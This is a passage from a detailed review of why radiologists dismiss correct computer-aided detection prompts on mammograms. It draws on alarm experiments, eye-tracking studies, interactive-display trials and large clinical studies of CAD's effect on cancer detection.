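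Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for faults. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and they had to work out whether its value was within a range that changed on every trial. Faults occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm. The others had either a perfect alarm, one that gave 32 false alarms alongside 40 correct ones, or one that missed 32 of the 40 faults.

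Students still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms from the system that gave false warnings, compared with 96% for the perfect alarm and 100% for the one that missed faults. The false warnings had a larger effect on response time. Students took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alarm, up from 0.41 seconds with the perfect one, and Dixon and colleagues think the students were double-checking the gauge. Students also agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

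When 44% of alarms were false, people who could check them became much slower but dismissed few of the correct ones. This only weakly supports the idea that false marks cause radiologists to dismiss correct prompts, although the share of marks that were correct was far lower in early CAD than the 56% in this experiment.

False alarms also weakened reliance. The students who received them did worse on the joystick task even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Missed faults had no measurable effect on compliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested the same question with a visual search task in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and Manzey and colleagues list their result among those that challenge the idea that reliance and compliance are independent.

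Mammogram readers seem to rely on the absence of marks. Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports on a study led by Stephen Taplin, whose team selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000. When the software did not mark a visible lesion, doctors were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without the software. The reanalysis of the British paper forms also suggested that readers rely on the absence of marks.

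### Changing the cues on the same mammograms

The alarm experiments suggest how mammogram readers might behave, but Zheng (2001) tested this directly in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* by varying the accuracy of the marks. Seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms from 120 cases, of which 85 had lesions (57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications) and 35 had none.

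Each radiologist read the images under five conditions. One had no marks. In the other four, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the lesions and made either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The last column gives the resulting PPV, assuming one mark per marked lesion.

| Share of lesions marked | False marks per image | Approximate PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 31% |
| 90% | 2 | 17% |
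| 50% | 2 | 10% |

Radiologists performed significantly better with the most accurate marks than with none, and their performance fell as the marks became less accurate. All seven radiologists showed the same trends. False marks affected performance more for masses, while the share of lesions marked affected it more for calcifications. Zheng did not offer a reason when summarising the results, but masses are easier to confuse with normal overlapping tissue, so a reader who has seen many false mass marks has more reason to doubt the next one. Calcifications are small and easy to overlook, and a reader who misses a cluster may only need it pointed out.

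Muralidhar and colleagues argued in 2008 that false marks do little harm because radiologists usually recognise and dismiss them quickly. Zheng's results are evidence against this, at least for software much worse than the commercial products. According to Health Imaging, the software in the Chicago study made 0.6 false marks per image. That is close to the lower of Zheng's two rates, at which the marks helped when 90% of lesions were marked.

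The results do not show how much of the decline came from dismissed prompts. Overall performance, or how well readers separate lesions from harmless tissue, can also fall because readers accept more false marks or the software marks fewer lesions. Zheng concluded that poor software could make readers worse both at the marked spots and elsewhere.

When the marks were less accurate, radiologists also missed more of the lesions that had no mark. This is the more surprising result, because if false marks weakened reliance, as false alarms did for the students with the joystick, the radiologists should have searched unmarked tissue more carefully and missed fewer lesions there.

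Attention may explain the difference. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, which reports laboratory experiments from 2023, suggests that a mark draws people to one area, so they search the rest less thoroughly. An eye-tracking study that Muralidhar and colleagues describe also found that prompts attracted readers' attention, and that solid, opaque prompts interfered with their search.

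False marks may also affect how people judge a lesion they have already found. In the first experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the image had an incorrect mark. The same laboratory saw this in some but not all of its other experiments, so the effect is uncertain.

### Do readers skip marks when there are many?

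Radiologists at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas suspected that they stopped checking marks when an examination had a large number of them. If so, an examination with ten marks should take little longer to read than one with two. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, using 1,832 mammograms that ten of the centre's radiologists had read in routine practice.

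Reading time was the interval between one signed report and the next. To limit interruptions, the analysis included only weekend sessions, when the radiologist was usually alone and could go home once the reading was done. It also excluded unusually long intervals. The software made a median of two marks per examination and a maximum of 17, and 22% of examinations had none.

Each additional mark was associated with a 4.35% increase in the typical reader's time, after adjustment for the number of images, breast density and the radiologist's final assessment. If an examination without marks took 120 seconds, one mark would bring it to about 125 seconds and five marks to about 148. The increase varied between readers and was estimated to be between 1.7% and 7% per mark for 95% of them. Schwartz and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect tapered off as marks accumulated.

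This result contradicted the group's preliminary analysis of the same data, published in 2016, which had found no link between marks and reading time. The earlier analysis had little statistical power because it tested each radiologist separately, while the later one combined the data from all ten.

It agrees, however, with a 2010 study by Tchou and colleagues, in which an observer timed radiologists as they read without the CAD output and then as they reviewed it. Reviewing the output added 19% to the reading time, and it took longer when there were more mass or calcification marks. In a British study by Khoo and colleagues, reading took 25 seconds per case without CAD and 45 seconds with it. Being observed might have made Tchou's radiologists more conscientious than usual. Schwartz and colleagues avoided this problem by using old records, but they could not tell what the radiologists were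 looking at during the extra seconds. Complicated breast tissue might both lead to more marks and take longer to read, and the adjustments may not have fully accounted for this.

Few examinations had very large numbers of marks, so the finding is most reliable for small and moderate numbers. Within that range, the finding makes it unlikely that radiologists dismissed correct prompts mainly because they didn't look at them. CADET II found no link between the number of marks and dismissal, which supports the same conclusion, but with only 16 dismissals the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

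Checking marks still takes a lot of time when nearly all of them are false. At about 5 seconds per mark, a radiologist would spend roughly 3.6 hours checking the 2,507 prompts in the early CAD example, for one chance to catch a cancer they had missed. Checking the 127 prompts from the AI system would take about 11 minutes.

### Number of marks, PPV and prevalence

Readers might respond less to correct prompts because each image has many marks, because few of the marks are correct, or because few of the women have cancer. These explanations are easy to confuse, and radiologists using early CAD faced all three conditions at once.

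For software that detects a fixed share of cancers, the number of false marks and the prevalence of cancer determine the positive predictive value (PPV). An experimenter therefore cannot change one of these three without changing at least one of the others.

In a test set where 25% of the women had cancer, instead of the 0.8% in the example, the early CAD software would still make 2.5 false marks per examination, but 1 prompt in 12 would be correct instead of 1 in 358. That is a higher proportion than the AI system achieves in ordinary screening. Readers in the Chicago and Florence studies therefore saw a much higher proportion of correct prompts than the same software would have given them in a clinic, yet they still dismissed most of the correct prompts on cancers they had missed.

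The main experiments changed different things:

| Study | What varied | What varied with it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues | How often faults occurred | PPV of the alarms | Many unanswered alarms at a PPV of 50% or lower, far fewer when people could check |
| Dixon and colleagues | False alarms, with faults in half of all trials | Number of alarms and PPV | Much slower responses, slightly fewer correct alarms accepted |
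| Zheng | False marks and share of lesions marked, on the same images | Number of marks and PPV | Worse detection with less accurate marks |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Number of marks, in routine practice | Probably the PPV of each mark | Longer reading with more marks |

Zheng kept prevalence fixed, so the rarity of cancer cannot explain the decline in performance. But 71% of the cases had a lesion, and even the worst software had a PPV of about 10%, more than 30 times the 0.3% in the early CAD example. The experiment shows that false marks can worsen readers' performance even under fairly favorable conditions. Estimating how much further performance would fall at a PPV of 0.3% requires extrapolation.

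Schwartz and colleagues could not separate the effect of the number of marks from that of the positive predictive value (PPV). An examination with ten marks probably does not have ten times the chance of cancer of an examination with one mark, so each of its marks is less likely to be correct. If either a large number of marks or a low PPV discouraged readers from checking, the time spent per mark should have fallen as the number of marks rose, but it did not.

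None of these experiments varied prevalence with radiologists. Doing so could separate a reader's response to the prompts from their general reluctance to recall anyone when cancer is rare. An experiment could also hold PPV constant. Early CAD with 2.5 false marks per examination would have the same PPV as the AI system in the example if one woman in six had cancer. If readers still dismissed more correct prompts from early CAD than from the AI system, low PPV could not be the reason.

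Some designs reduce the number of marks that readers see without improving the detection software. In *Computer-aided detection schemes*, Zheng, Leader and colleagues (2004) capped the marks per case in a set of 500 cases, 300 of them with malignant masses. They evaluated only the software's performance, so their work cannot show whether readers would trust the remaining marks more. Rianne Hupse and colleagues in Nijmegen hid the marks until the radiologist asked about a particular spot. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, this appeared to work better than displaying prompts throughout. Hiding marks spares readers most of the false ones, but readers then consult the software only about spots they already have doubts about, so the benefit may not come from showing fewer marks.

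The timing of marks can affect how people respond to correct ones, even when the number of marks, PPV and prevalence stay the same. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants searched mammograms for rare cancers that the researchers had inserted. The researchers made sure these cancers were clear to anyone who looked straight at them. Participants missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when the marks appeared after their own search, but 6% when the marks were there from the start. People may be less willing to change their minds once they have searched and found nothing. However, showing marks from the start might lead people to search unmarked areas less thoroughly.

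### Learning from rare successes

The laboratory experiments gave people far better feedback than a radiologist gets. In the joystick experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student's response was right. A radiologist may never learn that a dismissed prompt was correct.

This gives radiologists a distorted sample of the software's performance. In the early CAD example, the software gives one useful prompt per 1,000 women. A radiologist who recognises a third of these prompts will see one success per 3,000 women, after about 7,500 false marks, which fits the estimate by Nishikawa's team. The other two useful prompts will look like false marks at the time, so the software will seem about a third as helpful as it is.

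With the AI system, the same radiologist would still see one success for every 3,000 women, because the number of missed cancers would be no higher. But there would be only about 360 false marks between successes. Fewer false marks make the software less annoying and each prompt more credible, but the radiologist does not see proof of its value any more often.

There is little direct evidence on how readers' responses change over time. Muralidhar and colleagues cite an editorial by Hall estimating that getting used to CAD takes anywhere from weeks to years. They also cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which every observer's performance with CAD changed significantly after training. Neither source addresses whether readers accepted a larger share of correct prompts as they gained experience. The Chicago finding on experience was about experience with mammograms, not with the software.

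Training may also have limits if the marks contain too little information. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, a study of readers looking for small growths in the lung, suggests that a mark alone may not be enough to help readers separate true findings from false ones, and that they may also need the software's estimate of how likely each finding is to be real.

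## Why readers reject a correct prompt after looking at it

A radiologist can miss a visible cancer by never looking at it (a search error) or by looking at it and deciding that it is harmless (a judgement error). Developers designed early CAD to prevent search errors. According to *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), a Dutch study, the developers assumed that radiologists would act on a missed lesion once the software marked it. That assumption is reasonable for cancers the radiologist never looked at, but much less so for those the radiologist has already examined and passed as normal.

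### What a prompt can repair

A prompt can correct a search error without being good evidence of cancer. It only has to mark the right place, because the lesion may look suspicious enough once the radiologist sees it. After a judgement error, the radiologist has already looked at the spot, so the prompt can help only by making them more suspicious of the same tissue.

Early CAD prompts were weak evidence of cancer. In the earlier example, a CAD prompt multiplied the odds of cancer by only 3.5, compared with about 73 for a prompt from the AI system. Either kind of prompt would add less if the software had reacted to features the radiologist had already considered.

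Prompts don't always prevent search errors, because someone who looks at the right spot may still not recognise what is there. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, tracked students' eyes as they looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. In some displays, a yellow square surrounded every letter, showing the students where to look but not which letter was the T. The squares reduced misses of the faintest Ts, mainly by drawing the students' eyes to letters they would otherwise have skipped. When students still missed a faint T, they had usually looked close to it. A radiologist checking prompts from early CAD systems is in a similar position, since nearly all the marked spots are harmless and the marks don't show which ones are not harmless.

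### How misses divide between search and judgement

Researchers usually estimate how misses divide into search, recognition and decision errors by tracking readers' eyes. Kundel and colleagues introduced the standard scheme in 1978, in a study of lung nodules on chest X-rays. If the reader's eyes never rest on the lesion, the miss is a search error. If they rest on it for less than about half a second in total, it is a recognition error. If they rest on it longer and the reader still doesn't report it, it is a decision error.

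Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied this scheme in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*. Seventeen readers, including six breast specialists and seven residents, each viewed 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a mass. They clicked on what they took to be the mass or declared the image normal, and the first click ended the trial. Readers who clicked on a harmless spot may therefore have stopped before looking at the real mass, so the last row of the table excludes those trials.

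| Images and readers | Never looked (search) | Looked briefly (recognition) | Looked for longer (decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1978 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Mammograms, 1996, experts | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mammograms, 1996, novices | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Mammograms, 2021, all misses | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| Mammograms, 2021, misses without a click elsewhere | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The 1996 figures come from a study by Krupinski in which three experts missed only eight cancers in total, so 25% means two cancers. The 2021 test had far more misses and gave the same split. *Visual search in breast imaging*, a 2019 review by Gandomkar and Mello-Thoms, likewise estimates that 70% of missed lesions attract the reader's gaze.

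An older experiment is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Mello-Thoms, Hardesty and Sumkin (2005), in *Effects of lesion conspicuity on visual search in mammogram reading*, showed four experienced mammographers the mammograms on which clinicians had found 15 cancers, along with the same women's previous mammograms. On the previous mammograms, readers looked at 57% of the masses and reported 40% of those they looked at. Taken literally, these figures mean that readers never looked at slightly more than half of the masses they missed, yet Mello-Thoms and colleagues concluded that most unreported masses had attracted some attention. They may have counted the two views of each breast separately, which would explain the discrepancy.

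Eye tracking is also limited because it shows where readers' eyes pointed but not what they took in. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, when readers' eyes were within 2 degrees of the mass, their next eye movement landed on it only about a third of the time. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes a more extreme case, in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla, even though their eyes had rested on it for an average of a third of a second. A prompt would presumably have made them see it, so prompts may correct some recognition errors as well as search errors.

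Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, drew the opposite conclusion from a much larger group of readers. In PERFORMS, British breast-screening readers test themselves on difficult cases. About 700 people read each of the three sets of 120 cases analysed. They missed 16% of the malignant cases, reporting 11.45% as normal and 4.12% as benign. Chen and colleagues concluded that in most of these misses the reader had not seen the abnormality, rather than seen it and misinterpreted it.

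A report of "normal" doesn't show that the reader failed to look. A reader who examined a faint density and took it for ordinary breast tissue would give the same report as one who never looked at it.

Part of the disagreement may also be about recognition errors. Li and colleagues cite estimates that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, which includes both search and recognition errors. In the 2021 mammogram test, these two types made up 61% of all misses. Readers who looked at a mass for only a third of a second would probably say they hadn't seen it, which would be true in the sense that they hadn't recognized it.

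Based on the eye-tracking figures, readers would accept between 25% and 34% of the correct prompts on cancers they had missed if prompts corrected every search error and nothing else. With early CAD, readers in Chicago accepted 29% and those in Florence 34%. The match may be partly a coincidence, because prompts probably fail to correct some search errors and do correct some judgement errors, and neither study tracked the readers' eyes. Still, a dismissal rate of around 70% is about what one would expect from software that mainly corrects oversights.

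### What AI marks do to readers' gaze

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how current AI affects where readers look. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI product, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The team deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and put false marks on another 14. It was right about the remaining 26 cancers and 6 normal cases.

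When the AI missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixated on fewer spots per second (0.44, compared with 0.47 without AI). On cases with false marks, fixations were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the team as writing that true AI suggestions "did not alter fixation behavior".

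The lack of change could mean that readers were already looking at the marked cancers, so a correct mark gave them nowhere new to look. This is weak evidence, though, because the rate and length of fixations across a whole case don't show whether the reader's eyes reached the cancer. With ten readers, the test could also have missed a small effect, and the readers had already seen every case before the AI session, which always came second.

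*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, measured how long radiologists looked at the lesion itself. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, this time rose from 4.4 seconds without AI to 5.4 seconds with it, while the share of the breast that readers looked at directly fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. Readers first looked at the lesion after 3.4 seconds without AI and 3.8 seconds with it, which was not a significant difference. So the marks mostly led readers to look longer at places they would have looked at anyway.

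### Showing a score when the reader asks

If most misses are errors of judgement, software should help more when it assesses spots the reader is already considering. The Dutch study from 2010 tested a display that showed no marks until the reader clicked on a spot. If the software had found something there, the display outlined it and gave a score for how suspicious it was. The display never marked a place the reader hadn't chosen to check, so it could not correct search errors, and any benefit had to come from better judgement.

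Four screening radiologists and five other people with some skill in reading mammograms each read 120 cases with and without the display. Forty cases had a cancerous mass that the original screening had missed, and the software had detected 33 of them. Readers located an average of 25.1% of the cancers without the display and 34.8% with it, while falsely recalling fewer than 10% of the healthy women. The radiologists improved less than the others, from 24.9% to 29.3%.

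The software recorded the clicks, which gives another estimate of how often readers overlook a cancer. On average, readers neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 correctly marked regions, or 12%. The 41 include cancers the readers found, so as a share of only the regions they missed, the figure would be nearer a fifth, not far below the eye-tracking figures. Oversights are probably more common in ordinary screening, because these readers knew roughly how many of the cases were abnormal. That gave them good reason to search thoroughly, and they clicked on half of the false regions too.

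The researchers also tested a formula that averaged the suspicion score a reader gave each reported spot in the unaided session with the software's score. For the radiologists, the formula gave a detection rate of 32.7%, compared with 29.3% when they used the software's scores themselves. One radiologist's rate fell from 30.2% to 25.7% with the display, although the formula would have given 37.0%. Four radiologists are too few to establish a difference, and the non-radiologists did better than the formula. Still, the result suggests that the software's scores contained useful information that some of the radiologists did not act on.

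Hupse and colleagues then compared this kind of display with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once with each system. Unaided, readers averaged 0.57 on a scale that combined finding cancers with avoiding false alarms. Prompts made no difference, but the interactive display raised the average to 0.62.

AuntMinnieEurope also reports that readers had a sensitivity of 84% with prompts (67 of 80 cancers) and 91% with the interactive display (73 of 80). A single count out of 80 is odd for twelve readers, so these figures may instead be the number of cancers the software could mark in each mode. If so, the software could mark six more cancers in the interactive mode, and the comparison was not quite even.

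Ordinary prompts had no measurable effect, even though they can point out what readers have overlooked, while a display that cannot do this helped. This is good evidence that readers missed masses mainly because they misjudged them. The same may not be true of calcifications, which are small and easy to overlook. Both interactive studies concentrated on masses, as did the eye-tracking test by Wolfe and colleagues.

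### Committing to an opinion before the marks appear

Radiologists using ordinary early CAD were also asked to reach an opinion before they saw any marks. Melina Kunar's experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested whether this makes people more likely to dismiss a correct mark. Each of the two experiments had 20 paid volunteers from the University of Warwick, who averaged about 19 years old and had no previous training in reading mammograms. Before they began, Kunar showed them examples of cancers and checked that they could recognise one.

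Participants judged 1,000 mammograms for each arrangement, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box correctly marked 60 of the cancers, was in the wrong place for 20, and was absent for the other 20. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a box.

In the second experiment, giving an opinion before seeing the box raised misses of correctly marked cancers from 6% to 11%. But it lowered misses across all cancers from 29% to 21%, with no significant difference in false alarms. The advantage came from the images where the box was in the wrong place, because a misplaced box that appeared at once seems to have drawn people away from the real cancer.

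Part of this overall advantage may not be real. Participants only had to answer whether a cancer was present, so those who wrongly accepted a box on harmless tissue were still marked correct if the image contained a cancer elsewhere. Kunar thinks participants sometimes trusted the late box over their own judgement in such cases.

The result also depends on how often the software is right, and in the experiment it correctly marked only 60% of the cancers. A rough calculation from Kunar's averages suggests that showing the boxes immediately would reduce misses overall if the software correctly marked more than about 75–85% of cancers. The threshold is a range because it is unclear how the averages weight the different kinds of box, and the calculation assumes that people would respond to each kind as they did in the experiment. The AI system at Johns Hopkins correctly marked 85% of cancers,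 so the Warwick result does not clearly support delaying its marks.

Kunar's first experiment let participants choose whether to see the box after giving their opinion. They asked for it on only 34% of the images, and they missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically. False alarms fell from 30% to 17%. This seems to contradict the studies of interactive CAD, but Kunar's display showed a plain box with no score, which added little information for someone who had already looked at the spot. Kunar attributes the difference to the low uptake and to the much higher share of cancers in the study by Hupse and colleagues.

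### Weighing the explanations

Kunar suggests that people who have already given an answer may discount evidence against it, which would explain why they dismissed more correct marks when the marks appeared late. Radiologists may behave the same way. Mello-Thoms and colleagues found that mammographers spent about 70% of their viewing time gathering support for an idea they had already formed. When they looked at a mass at all, they did so within two seconds. If opinions form that early, a radiologist may settle on one before considering the marks, even when the marks are on screen from the start.

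However, the effect of timing was modest. It led Kunar's participants to miss only 5% of the correctly marked cancers, and haste could explain some of those misses, since their second answers averaged about half a second. The cancers were also clear to anyone who looked straight at them, so a late mark should have been easy to accept. Radiologists also do not always stick to their own opinions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 study from Milan in which six breast radiologists sometimes followed AI advice even when it was wrong.

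The appearance of the lesion probably matters more. In the 2005 experiment, mammographers looked at 66% of the masses on the mammograms that had led to a diagnosis, and reported 71% of those. On the same women's previous mammograms, they looked at 57% of the masses but reported only 40% of those, probably because the earlier cancers looked much less like cancer. The experiment by Wolfe and colleagues also suggests that appearance matters, since readers were slow and inaccurate on some images and fast and accurate on others, while a reader's own speed had almost no relation to accuracy. In CADET II, too, readers ignored more correct marks on subtle lesions.

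But harmless-looking lesions can't explain every rejection, because Hupse's readers did better on the same mammograms when the software gave a suspicion score instead of an ordinary prompt. An ordinary prompt only marks a location. A radiologist who disagrees with it can't tell whether the software rated the spot as barely or highly suspicious, and after thousands of false marks, "barely" is the natural guess. Hupse and colleagues suggest that when the score differed from the reader's impression, the reader paid more attention and may have made a better decision.

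Their experiment can't show that the score itself helped, because the interactive display also hid most of the false marks and showed its output while the reader was still deciding. To separate these effects, researchers could show every reader the same marks at the same moment, but give scores to only half the readers. They could then repeat the test with the marks delayed.

A score tells the radiologist how suspicious a mark is but not which feature of the tissue made it so, and two of the seven radiologists in the study by Watanabe and colleagues still dismissed a correct prompt with a score of 78. Low scores may even encourage dismissal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram from the Nottingham study on which six of the ten readers had marked a harmless spot for recall without AI. The AI then put three false marks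 on it, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10, and only two readers marked a spot for recall. The low scores may have reassured the others, rightly in this case, but a low score on a real cancer could have the same effect.

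## What dismissal did to cancer detection with early CAD

In the two test sets that recorded dismissals, radiologists dismissed about 70% of the correct prompts on cancers they had missed. If they did the same in clinical practice, early CAD must have helped them find far fewer extra cancers than its supporters expected. Large American studies found little or no gain in cancer detection, although dismissal is only one of several possible reasons.

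### The promised gain

The claim that CAD could prevent 77% of missed cancers comes from Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000). They collected 1,083 screening mammograms on which radiologists at 13 facilities had found a cancer, along with the most recent earlier mammogram for 427 of them. With hindsight, 286 of the earlier mammograms (67%) showed the cancer. Panels of radiologists also reviewed the earlier mammograms blind and judged that 115 warranted a recall. The software correctly marked 89 of those (77%).

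The team estimated how often radiologists miss cancers by adding the 115 misses to the 427 cancers found, for a total of 542. That gives a sensitivity of 79% and a false-negative rate of 21%. The 115 women are counted twice, once when a radiologist missed the cancer and once when a radiologist found it later. Counting them twice is reasonable if each round of screening finds and misses about as many cancers as the last, but the estimate leaves out cancers found between screens.

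If radiologists had recalled all 89 women with a correct prompt, they would have found 516 of the 542 cancers (95% sensitivity), 21% more than they did. This estimate assumes that they would have accepted all 89 prompts, but no radiologist in the study had to decide whether to act on them.

Warren Burhenne and colleagues also concluded that CAD need not increase recalls, because 14 radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before they had the software and 7.6% afterwards. Those rates were measured separately, in live practice, so they cannot show whether radiologists who kept their recall rates so steady would have accepted the 89 prompts.

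The number of cancers that count as missed also depends on how readily the reviewers would recall patients for further tests. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) started from 377 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis. Three reviewing radiologists wanted further tests in 313 of these cases (83%), but the area they chose matched the cancer in only 177.

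American clinics adopted CAD before anyone had measured its effect on a large scale. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to cover it in 2000, according to Imaging Technology News (2015). Clinics could charge Medicare about $7 extra for using CAD, and private insurers more than $20, but received nothing extra for double reading. In a study of Medicare patients cited by Masud and colleagues, CAD use rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. By 2016, about 92% of digital mammography practices had it.

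### The measured gain

In an early clinical study, the improvement in cancer detection was close to what CAD had promised. At a community breast centre in Plano, Texas, Freer and Ulissey (2001) recorded radiologists' decisions on 12,860 mammograms before and after they saw the prompts. The prompts raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, a gain of 19.5%. They also led to about 154 extra recalls, of which roughly one in 19 found a cancer, about the same yield as the recalls the radiologists made without the software.

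The radiologists achieved this while dismissing 97.4% of the marks, as Nover and colleagues note. But the 49 cancers included only those that the radiologists found, with or without the prompts. If they missed a cancer and then dismissed the correct prompt for it, the woman would have gone undiagnosed and would not appear in the count. The radiologists therefore appear to have accepted all eight correct prompts on cancers they had missed, but this would appear true however many others they had dismissed. They also knew that prompts would follow, so they may have read less carefully the first time. In that case, some of the eight extra detections only made up for a weaker first reading.

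In CADET II, one reader using CAD did about as well as two readers without it. The main report, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), covers 31,057 women at three English centres. Among the women who had both kinds of reading, the reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and the double readers found 199. According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008), double reading finds 4–14% more cancers than single reading. CAD may have given single readers a similar gain, but the trial cannot confirm this because it did not test single readers without CAD.

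The trial gives a direct estimate of how many cancers were missed because correct prompts were dismissed. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* reports that 68% of the 29 cancers recalled only by the double readers, or about 20, had a correct prompt. If the reader with CAD had accepted those prompts, they would have found 218 of the 227 cancers, or 96% instead of 87%.

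AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports 16 dismissals, which would put the figure at 94%. It also reports that the reader with CAD missed 41 cancers instead of 29, so the two analyses must have counted recalls differently.

Three larger studies compared ordinary American practice with and without CAD. All used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network that links mammography records to cancer registries. The linked records allowed researchers to count a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it within a year of a negative screen.

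Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first, published in 2007. His team studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities began using CAD between 1998 and 2002. Sensitivity there rose by 3.6 percentage points, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the true sensitivity with CAD could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 89%. The recall rate rose by almost a third, and the team estimated that CAD caused 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

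Fenton's second study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports 7,722 cancers, including 1,013 in women screened with CAD. Sensitivity did not change significantly. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) notes that the team assumed radiologists used CAD on every mammogram once their facility had adopted it. If they sometimes left it off, the study would have underestimated CAD's effects.

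Constance Lehman's team then studied digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009 and published the results in 2015. In the study, 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it, and the women had 3,159 cancers. Sensitivity was slightly lower with CAD, a difference that could easily be chance. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience with CAD does not explain it.

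In the table, the first figure in each pair is without CAD and the second is with CAD.

| Study | Comparison | Sensitivity | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey, 2001 | Same reader before and after prompts | Unknown | 6.5%, 7.7% | 3.2, 3.8 |
| CADET II, 2008 | Two readers, or one with CAD | 87.7%, 87.2% | 3.4%, 3.9% | 7.1, 7.0 |
| Fenton, 2007 | Seven facilities before and after adoption | 80.4%, 84.0% | 10.1%, 13.2% | 4.15, 4.20 |
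| Fenton, 2011 | Facilities that adopted CAD, before and after | No significant change | 8.4%, 8.9% | No significant change |
| Lehman, 2015 | Digital mammograms without and with CAD | 87.3%, 85.3% | 9.1%, 8.7% | 4.1, 4.1 |

Some large studies were negative, but AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* reports that Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that CAD improved sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls.

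### How much gain to expect when readers dismiss prompts

The expected gain is the product of three shares:

rise in sensitivity = share of cancers missed unaided × share of misses correctly marked × share of those prompts accepted

The table below starts with the figures from Warren Burhenne and colleagues. The middle column replaces their assumption of full acceptance with the 29% acceptance rate from the Chicago test. The last column also uses the share of missed cancers that the software marked in Chicago (42%).

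| | All prompts accepted | 29% accepted | 29% accepted, fewer misses marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed unaided | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Misses correctly marked | 77% | 77% | 42% |
| Those prompts accepted | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Rise in sensitivity | 16 points | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Sensitivity with CAD | 95% | 84% | 82% |
| Extra cancers found | 21% | 6% | 3% |

If the software marked 77% of the cancers radiologists missed, dismissal removes more than 11 of the promised 16 points. If it marked 42%, dismissal removes about 6, and most of the remaining shortfall comes from cancers the software didn't mark.

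The large studies provide stronger evidence against the promised 21% gain in cancer detection than against a smaller one. At Fenton's seven facilities, radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 screens before CAD and 4.20 with it (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 5.0). A 21% gain would have raised the rate to 5.0, and a 6% gain to 4.4. Lehman's more precise study estimated that the odds of finding a cancer were between 16% lower and 15% higher with CAD than without it, which excludes a gain of 21% but not one of 3% or 6%.

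In the 2011 study, the odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.33). Starting from a sensitivity of 79%, that interval corresponds to sensitivities of 76–83%. This range includes the 82% in the last column, but the 84% in the middle column is just above it.

Dismissal at the Chicago rate would therefore almost explain the disappointing results by itself. Even a real gain of a few points would be hard to detect. Fenton's team calculated in 2007 that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to have a good chance of detecting an effect on sensitivity.

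### Other reasons for a small gain

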